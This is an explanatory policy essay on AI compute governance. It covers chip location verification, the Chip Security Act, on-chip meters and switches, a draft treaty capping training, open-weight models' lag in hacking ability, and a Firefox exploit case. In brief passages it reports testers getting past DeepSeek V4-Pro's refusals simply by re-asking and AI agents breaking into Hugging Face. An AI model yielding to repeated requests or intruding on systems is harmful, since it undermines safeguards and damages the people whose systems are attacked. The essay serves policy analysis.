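A limit on chip sales takes effect once, when a chip leaves the country. Monitoring can continue for as long as someone uses the chip, and can reveal where it is, who is renting it or what kind of work it is doing. Officials can seek this information about a chip of any speed, so monitoring should go out of date more slowly than a sales limit based on performance.

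Much of the technology is unfinished. In April 2026 Ansari rated the readiness of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware. Some can be deployed now, near-term measures need engineering but no new science, others still need research, and a few are speculative.

### Locating a chip

The leading method of location verification times a chip's reply to a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, which proves its identity, and the server measures how long the reply took. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

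maximum distance in km = 300 × reply time in milliseconds / 2

A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server it is answering. Suppose a company has permission to use a chip in Malaysia, and a server in Kuala Lumpur checks its location. If the chip were in Shenzhen, in southern China, about 2,500 kilometres away, its reply would take at least 17 milliseconds. A faster reply therefore rules out Shenzhen, but a slower one proves little because the network may just be congested.

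IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 think-tank report, found that manufacturers could add this kind of location check fairly cheaply, with software alone. The method is less precise than GPS but harder to fool. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that GPS signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls. Researchers have demonstrated timed replies on Nvidia's H100, using Google's cloud servers. IAPS has estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That is small compared with the $1 billion of Nvidia chips that journalists traced to China.

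*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, is more cautious. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and expects the system to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends physical inspections to follow up leads, and a single organisation to track where each chip should be, even after resale.

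One weakness is that a smuggled chip may never reply, so Barnett wants new chips to work only if they can prove where they are. This would not help with the many chips people already own.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether anyone has diverted them. The Commerce Department could choose timed replies, regular audits or other methods.

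*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the original bill with the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the bill at length.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips have a basic security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Companies report failed checks and tampering | Rule within 180 days | Rule within one year |
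| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

If the president signed the later version this December, the stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030. By then, if algorithms keep getting three times more efficient each year, a developer would need only 1/81 as much compute to match a given model's performance. Meanwhile, companies would have exported four more years' worth of chips with weaker protection or none.

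Rehman also objects that the bill describes audits as "periodic". If owners know when inspectors are coming, they can move anything incriminating beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors also make short-notice visits. Commerce could reduce this problem by also using timed replies and sending inspectors wherever a chip fails to reply. Another clause allows but does not require Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user.

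The chip industry has opposed the bill since 2025. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could meet them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when asked to confirm his account. But it is hard to argue that tracking is impossible after Nvidia's announcement on 30 November that specialist cloud companies outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American government audits.

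The commercial objection is stronger. Foreign customers may distrust chips that report to the US government, and Transformer notes that some could turn to Huawei, although its chips are much weaker. Chinese officials have already questioned the security of Nvidia's products. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether technical controls can replace enforcement by officials. They probably can't, since someone still has to investigate the chips that fail a check. But the Bureau of Industry and Security has few staff, and failed checks would help it decide where to send them.

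The act is now close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed and that leaders could release the text within days. The act's wording may differ from the March version. The defence bill would also include a ban on sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and tighter controls on chipmaking machines, both from separate bills. When senators questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang the same day, he acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, though in 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

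### Checking who rents the chips

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might run ordinary cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A location check that times the chip's reply would give the same result in both cases.

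Know-your-customer rules require cloud companies to verify a customer's identity, owners, key staff and stated purpose, much as DNA suppliers check their customers. Cloud companies could also add up the chip-hours each customer uses and alert officials when the total approaches a legal threshold. They already collect these figures for billing and would not have to look at a customer's code or data.

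Software can also guess what a customer is doing from power use and network traffic. In one test that Ansari describes, programs recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Even 95% accuracy could produce many false alarms. If one job in 100 were a training run that officials cared about, and the software misclassified 5% of those runs and 5% of all other jobs, only about one alarm in six would be correct.

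A cloud company sees only its own customers. Someone can split a training run across several companies, or rent from a company in a country with weaker rules. Officials can piece together what happened only if the companies share information, but competitors and foreign governments may not want to share it.

### Meters and switches inside the chip

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of a chip or server that report or limit how people use it. The simplest is a meter that counts operations, which a regulator could use to check how much training compute a developer reports using. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner. A more secure design would seal the chip in an enclosure with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip down.

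Other designs would make a chip stop, or run at a small fraction of its speed, unless it regularly received a signed licence. One would spread about 10,000 small locking circuits across the chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari suspects that the circuits would need more than this once engineers add protection against tampering.

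Chips can also certify which program they are running without revealing its data. Current versions cannot yet do this for jobs that run on many AI chips at once, such as frontier training runs.

| Measure | Ansari's rating in April 2026 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Deployable now | Each company sees only its own customers |
| Physical inspection | Deployable now | Takes a lot of staff and is not continuous |
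| Know-your-customer rules | Near-term | Companies have to coordinate |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Versions that strongly resist tampering need research |
| Registry of chips | Near-term | Needs secure identification for each chip |
| Meters on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Off-switches on the chip | Needs research | Owners have physical access to the chip |
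| Remote shut-off by a foreign government | Needs research, and politically speculative | Few countries would accept it |
| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | Speculative | No prototype |

The measures that are ready mostly suit a government supervising companies in its own country. Rivals who wanted to check each other's training runs would need some of the least developed measures. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in all. If the compute needed for today's capabilities fell 3x a year, it would fall between 400-fold and 6,600-fold over that period.

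The features don't have to be impossible to defeat. Ansari argues that it is enough if cheating costs companies more than complying, and if tampering by governments leaves traces that inspectors can find. Even a government would find it impractical to physically alter thousands of chips one by one, but it might interfere with them during design or manufacture, which is a more serious threat.

Remote shut-off has the same political problem as the Clipper chip, because few foreign customers want a product that another government can control. But buyers of advanced AI chips have very few other suppliers, unlike buyers of encryption, who had many.

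A government could make security features more attractive by offering easier export terms for chips that have them, such as faster licences or larger quotas. Ansari does not rate this option. It could start as soon as the features worked, and it would give manufacturers a commercial reason to develop them. But officials might relax an effective export restriction in exchange for a security feature that fails.

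### A treaty to cap training

The most ambitious monitoring proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to more capable general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, and believe it could wipe out humanity if anyone builds it before researchers know how to control it. They want the halt to last until researchers do, possibly for decades.

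| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | The owner must keep it at a registered, monitored site |

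The cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold and would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3. People could keep using existing models. Countries would register their clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would show whether anyone was using the chips for banned training. Member countries could trade chips fairly freely with each other but would refuse to sell them to countries that stayed out.

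The cluster limit helps enforce the training cap. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their rated 8-bit speed, they would reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in a week but would need two years to reach the cap of 10^24. Someone using only unmonitored chips could therefore reach the threshold easily but would have trouble reaching the cap.

The treaty would also let the head of its technical body respond to better algorithms by changing the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

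### Why the treaty limits research

Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but that the cap would not last without it. If algorithms keep improving 3x a year, monitors would have to watch clusters a third as large each year, and eventually home computers. Monitoring home computers may be impossible, and they consider it wrong anyway.

Progress can also come in jumps. One estimate is that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, and another such discovery could undo two years of planning without warning. Someone might also develop a kind of AI that needs few chips or no specialised ones.

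Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a similar international agency, which would receive reports directly from the hardware. The agency could lower the limit on computation to compensate for better algorithms. This is simpler and leaves researchers freer, but the agency would still have to find ever smaller training runs, and a lower limit does not make smaller clusters any easier to find.

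The treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP may already have lost some of its safety margin. Its drafters published it in November 2025 and thought it would be sufficient if countries adopted it then. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer with 10^24 FLOP can now match what took 3 × 10^24 a year ago, which is about what DeepSeek used to train V3. V3 was not catastrophically dangerous, but the drafters chose the cap partly to stay below its level.

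### Enforcement, scientific freedom and power

Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find data centres with 100,000 H100s easily and those with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Their limit of 16 H100s therefore depends on sales records, police work and informants. Governments would also have to let rivals check military sites. Scher and colleagues cite precedents such as START I, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 1994 and led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities.

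Research would be even harder to check, since it can take place on a whiteboard. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models, and they suggest interviews and whistleblower protections. If AI systems learn to do the research, monitoring people will achieve much less. Members would first impose sanctions on a country that refused to stop, and could then go further. Barnett accepts that this might mean military force in extreme cases, so enforcement could itself start a war.

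Scientists could no longer freely test new methods in training runs above 10^22 FLOP, and some research would be illegal at any scale. The drafters promise exceptions for specific uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and note that governments already restrict some nuclear research. But AI research is spread across companies and universities that publish much of their work. In the United States, researchers could also make a strong case that their papers are protected speech.

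The treaty would also give two governments a veto over the most important AI research and the power to inspect data centres and question scientists. The drafters reply that having no treaty would be worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. This is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence may arrive fairly soon, since anyone else will see a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection against a speculative danger. Ansari adds that countries with few chips would have little say in any system based on compute.

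The drafters do not expect governments to sign soon. They propose starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information, and building up to the full treaty.

### What governments could not undo

Barnett, who helped draft the treaty, lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to impose such a halt later, and rates how easily they could reverse each one. The table gives most of these developments.

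| Development | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Algorithms keep improving | Almost impossible |
| A new approach to AI needs far less compute, or models gain much more from longer inference | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Chips spread too widely to track | Difficult |
| Too many factories make chips for governments to track production | Difficult |
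| Developers can train large models across small, scattered clusters | Difficult |
| Research limits fail | Difficult |
| Society comes to depend on AI progress | Difficult |
| Owners defeat the monitoring on their chips | Reversible |
| States refuse inspections | Reversible |
| AI companies gain political influence | Reversible |

The ratings are Barnett's judgement, not measurements, but the pattern makes sense. Nobody can make researchers forget a published method, but governments could in principle find and collect chips, at great expense. They can also replace a faulty monitoring system or change their minds about inspections.

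Training a dangerous model is hard to undo because the developer cannot prove to others that it has deleted every copy. Training spreads many copies over different machines, and the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. A model that took 10,000 or more chips to train may run on a few. If it does, monitoring would have to cover inference on much smaller clusters as well as training.

Some of these developments make others worse; untracked chips, for instance, become more dangerous as algorithms improve. Since nobody knows where the points of no return are, Barnett wants governments to act early by tracking chips, steering small buyers towards cloud services and keeping chip production concentrated. These steps are fairly cheap and would also help enforce existing export rules, so a government could take them without accepting his view of the risks. Limits on research are much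 harder to justify without accepting that view.

### The shrinking cluster

Location and customer checks stay accurate as training gets cheaper, but the clusters that governments need to check get smaller. Suppose a capability needs C operations today, a chip performs r operations a second, and training lasts T seconds. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, the smallest cluster that could train the model after t years is:

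chips = C / (r × T × g^t)

At the speed the treaty's drafters assume, 13,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The table shows how long it would be before smaller clusters could train a model to match the one from that run.

| Algorithmic progress per year | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57x | 5.7 years | 10.8 years | 14.9 years |
| 2.1x | 3.5 years | 6.6 years | 9.0 years |
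| 3x | 2.3 years | 4.4 years | 6.1 years |
| 10x | 1.1 years | 2.1 years | 2.9 years |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, then within four and a half years the cluster required would shrink from one that intelligence agencies could probably find to one they would probably miss. Someone willing to train for a year instead of 90 days would need only about a quarter as many chips, and could start sooner. Newer chips are also faster, so the cluster would need fewer of them than the table suggests.

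Algorithmic progress also makes chips that governments have already lost track of more useful. A hidden stock of 1,000 H100s can train next year what would take 3,000 today, if the chips still work. The hidden stock remains just as capable even though new tracked chips may soon far outnumber it. Better ways to train over ordinary internet connections add to the problem, because the chips no longer have to be in one place. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents.

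Each reduction in the threshold extends monitoring to more people who have done nothing wrong. Clusters of 10,000 chips belong mostly to large companies, which already deal with regulators. Universities and small firms own clusters of 100, and individuals own single chips. Ansari cites a warning that simply lowering the threshold for on-chip meters to catch small dangerous models would disrupt much harmless academic and business work.

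Monitoring lasts much longer if the aim is to watch the leading developers. They use the savings from falling costs to train larger models, so their data centres are growing, and better algorithms do not reduce the number of buildings and power lines that a site with 100,000 chips needs. A government that tracks those sites and knows who rents them can expect to see most new capabilities as they appear, even after it can no longer find everyone who copies them.

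## What can be done once a capable model is cheap to train or copy?

Barnett points out that a model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. Controls on training therefore lose most of their effect once a developer publishes the weights. Someone who downloads the model doesn't need a training run, which officials could detect, and may need too few chips to attract attention.

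A developer that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet can watch for misuse, ban customers, repair its safeguards or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently gives up these options, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo this training easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

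A developer could share a model's weights with a limited group instead of publishing them, which would give the authorities a chance to stop the weights from spreading further. But Barnett thinks it would be extremely difficult to confirm that nobody had made another copy.

### How long do open models take to catch up?

Edwards and Emberson (2026) compared models on Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. They found a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer for hacking skills, according to Lee and Barry (2026) in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings, also covers consumer hardware.

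| What the researchers compared | Delay | Date of finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, open-weight against closed models | 4 months on average | May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson |
| Hacking skills, open-weight against closed models | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 | AISI |
| Hacking skills, open-weight against closed models | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Lee and Barry |
| General ability, models that fit on a consumer graphics card against the frontier | A year or less | August 2025 | Epoch AI |

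It is unclear whether the delay is shrinking. AISI's figure for hacking has fallen from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's figure for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, on 70 short tasks, and it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. The simulated network had no active defenders, so neither result shows how the models would do against a well-protected target.

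The most recent comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in November, matched Anthropic's June model, Mythos 5, on three new and better-protected networks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights. The released model was still very capable at hacking.

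The improvement was fast, although different tests are hard to compare. In July, British and American testers had given the previous model, Kimi K3, an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The best closed models have also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

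Compute thresholds would miss many of the followers. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, below the EU's threshold. It scored about the same on the general index as xAI's Grok 4 had six months earlier, with roughly 1/86 of the compute. That ratio is a poor guide to algorithmic progress, because Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of compute for its ability and Moonshot may have saved some through distillation.

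The models are also cheap to use. At advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI notes that users can also adapt open-weight models to particular tasks and run them without sending data back to the developer.

### Using the delay

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", the period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare for it. She argues against trying to indefinitely prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading by tracking chips, restricting access to model weights and building safeguards into models.

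Toner's argument rests on the falling cost of any fixed capability. She imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept dropping. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Controls on AI misuse would likewise become more invasive and less effective. She does not apply this argument to controls aimed at the frontier, such as export rules meant to limit how many players can build the largest clusters.

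The time available for preparation is:

buffer = date the capability becomes widely available − date someone can clearly foresee it

Governments and developers can lengthen the buffer by testing for a dangerous ability earlier or by delaying the date when everyone has it. Companies can run trials that measure, for example, how much a model helps people make a biological weapon. Toner thinks the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens has already begun. Compute controls are one way to delay the later date. Under the formula for how long a developer with a smaller budget must wait, halving a follower's compute adds 11 months if the compute needed for the capability falls by a factor of 2.1 a year, 7.6 months if it falls by a factor of 3, and 3.6 months if it falls by a factor of 10. These figures assume that the follower has to train its own model. If it can download one, the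 control adds no delay.

Leading developers are best placed to use the delay because the performance effect usually lets them reach a dangerous capability first, although the access effect means that others will follow. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time before others catch up a "critical period". They want leading developers to warn governments during this period and to use their stronger models to build defences, such as tools that find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

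Many defences have nothing to do with AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use succeeds, and wider damage follows. Compute controls work on the first two stages. "Adaptation" covers the other three, where society can avoid the dangerous use, defend against it or remedy the damage. The table gives the paper's examples for an attack on a power grid or other vital system, and sorts some of Toner's suggestions about biological weapons in the same way.

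| Stage | Attack on vital computer systems | Deliberate release of a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid: make the attempt harder or riskier | International agreements to track and prosecute attackers | Screening of DNA orders |
| Defend: stop the attempt from succeeding | AI tools that find and repair flaws; shared warnings | Stocks of protective equipment; better disease monitoring |
| Remedy: limit the damage afterwards | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid | Factories that can quickly make more vaccines and treatments |

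Bernardi and colleagues compare adapting to AI with climate policy, where countries cut emissions but also prepare for the warming they can't prevent. By one estimate, 27% of the money spent on climate goes to adaptation. They point out that adaptation can be slow. Governments took decades to act against smoking after scientists understood the harm, but AI capabilities spread within months.

### A test case: Firefox in 2026

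In February this year, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for security flaws in the web browser Firefox and found 22, more than people had reported in any single month of 2025. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as highly serious and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, came out four months later.

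Anthropic announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. It held back a general release and let a few major technology companies use the model for defence under a programme called Project Glasswing, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Mozilla, which also got access, fixed 423 security bugs that month, about as many as in the previous 14 months together, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes this partly to the model and partly to better ways of directing models and filtering out their false alarms.

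But a patch can help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that in June, researchers gave Mythos 18 Firefox patches and it turned eight into working attacks. It also produced attacks from eight Windows patches, all within 18 hours. SecurityWeek notes that a Windows patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's computers. Turning such an attack into a real campaign would take further work.

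Open models then caught up. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access and delayed publishing the weights by two weeks. By October, *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) had shown that GLM-5.3 could attack six releases of Firefox using repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost about $1,000 to produce. This was a controlled test, but *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) points out that Firefox has more than 200 million users.

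Early access still helped Mozilla remove hundreds of flaws before anyone could search for them with an open model of similar ability. Attackers can't use those flaws against an up-to-date browser, so users are exposed to them only during the short period between when Mozilla publishes a repair and when they install it. Compute controls would not shorten that period, but Mozilla can by delivering repairs faster.

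Installing fixes promptly matters for other software too, because most cyberattacks use known flaws that companies have not yet fixed, according to Axios. AISI reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and to use AI in their defences. Both points support adaptation, because organisations can do much of this without waiting for new technology.

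It is unclear how much damage the spread of capable open models has done so far. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position after many serious flaws came to light in quick succession, in what people called "Black October". He mentions reports that emergency response teams were under strain, but takes this as a sign that the system is working. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that polls in June and September found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. However, both polls came before Black October, and surveys of individuals may miss attacks on companies.

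### When the delay is too short

Firefox is a favourable case because one organisation controls the code and can send repairs to every user. Most organisations depend on software from many suppliers. They have to test that each repair won't crash their systems, and some must shut down equipment to install it. Aspen Digital finds that since April new models have greatly sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair. If that continues, early access could leave defenders with a long list of weaknesses and no time to fix them.

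Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) expects cyber defence to take years to catch up, but the measured delay is four to seven months. Early access also helps only those who get it, and Chatham House warns that even a close ally of the United States or China is not guaranteed access to the best models in a crisis. Project Glasswing began with a few large companies, and a small hospital benefits from it only if the hospital's suppliers take part and it installs their fixes.

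Attackers have a lasting advantage in some areas. Nobody can repair the human immune system against every possible virus the way software makers can permanently remove a flaw. Heim and Pilz warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that a defender with a better model could not stop an attacker with a worse one. For such capabilities, they want governments to act early and, if necessary, restrict access to compute to make the delay much longer. Toner accepts that her strategy could fail if several threats arrived at once, or if someone discovered a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

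Preparation also costs money, and a delay does not provide it. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that Congress fund repairs for those least able to pay: volunteers who maintain open-source software, small businesses and local utilities. Large companies may rely on code that volunteers maintain, so leaving the volunteers without help would weaken everyone's security. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that efforts to keep models from bad actors may draw money and attention away from preparation, while concentrating power in a few companies and US agencies.

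This seems a fair criticism of a government that only restricts models. But a government doesn't have to choose between funding restrictions and funding repairs. Chip export controls cost it little compared with replacing the computers in a country's hospitals, and replacing them is much easier if attackers don't yet have the best tools.

### Should developers withhold dangerous weights?

A developer could lengthen the delay most directly by not publishing the weights of a dangerous model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, of SaferAI, as saying that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". He thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. On weapons of mass destruction, the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace*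 points out that when someone runs a model on local hardware, no company can see what they ask it or enforce its safeguards.

Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, defends open release. When OpenAI's agents broke into the platform in July, his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. He says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos considers that overstated. The example still does show that defenders benefit from a model they can run privately and that no supplier can withdraw during an emergency.

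Others doubt that restrictions can work. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute observes that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, constant inspections and even military confrontation. That effort could focus on controlling enriched uranium, a bottleneck that copied weights lack. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a June warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can confine strong hacking models to trustworthy users. CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* argues instead for a long-term, government-led defence strategy.

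Several proposals fall between full release and a ban. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would base each model's degree of openness on a rigorous assessment of its risks. An article in Lawfare suggests that such an assessment might be nearly impossible for an open model to pass, because attackers can remove the safeguards that would make a closed model acceptable. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 was a much weaker version of the same idea. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts that delay with OpenAI and Anthropic's policy, which has no end date and requires organisations to register before using the companies' most capable hacking models.

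A two-week delay is long enough to repair some urgent flaws in a well-run product, but not to prepare a hospital or a power company. A longer delay would help more, and a developer could tie it to progress on repairs instead of a fixed date. Getting every leading developer to agree would be difficult. Z.ai and Moonshot are Chinese, so an American law against publishing weights would not bind them and would only stop American companies from offering alternatives.

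The case for withholding weights is therefore strongest for abilities that are hard to defend against. For hacking, a delay of some months can do a lot of good if software makers use the time to fix vulnerabilities, and equally capable open models will probably appear soon whatever any one developer decides. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would be different, because no software update would protect its victims and its release could not be undone. Governments have more reason to seek an international agreement on that ability than on open-weight models in general, and developers can test for it before they publish a model.
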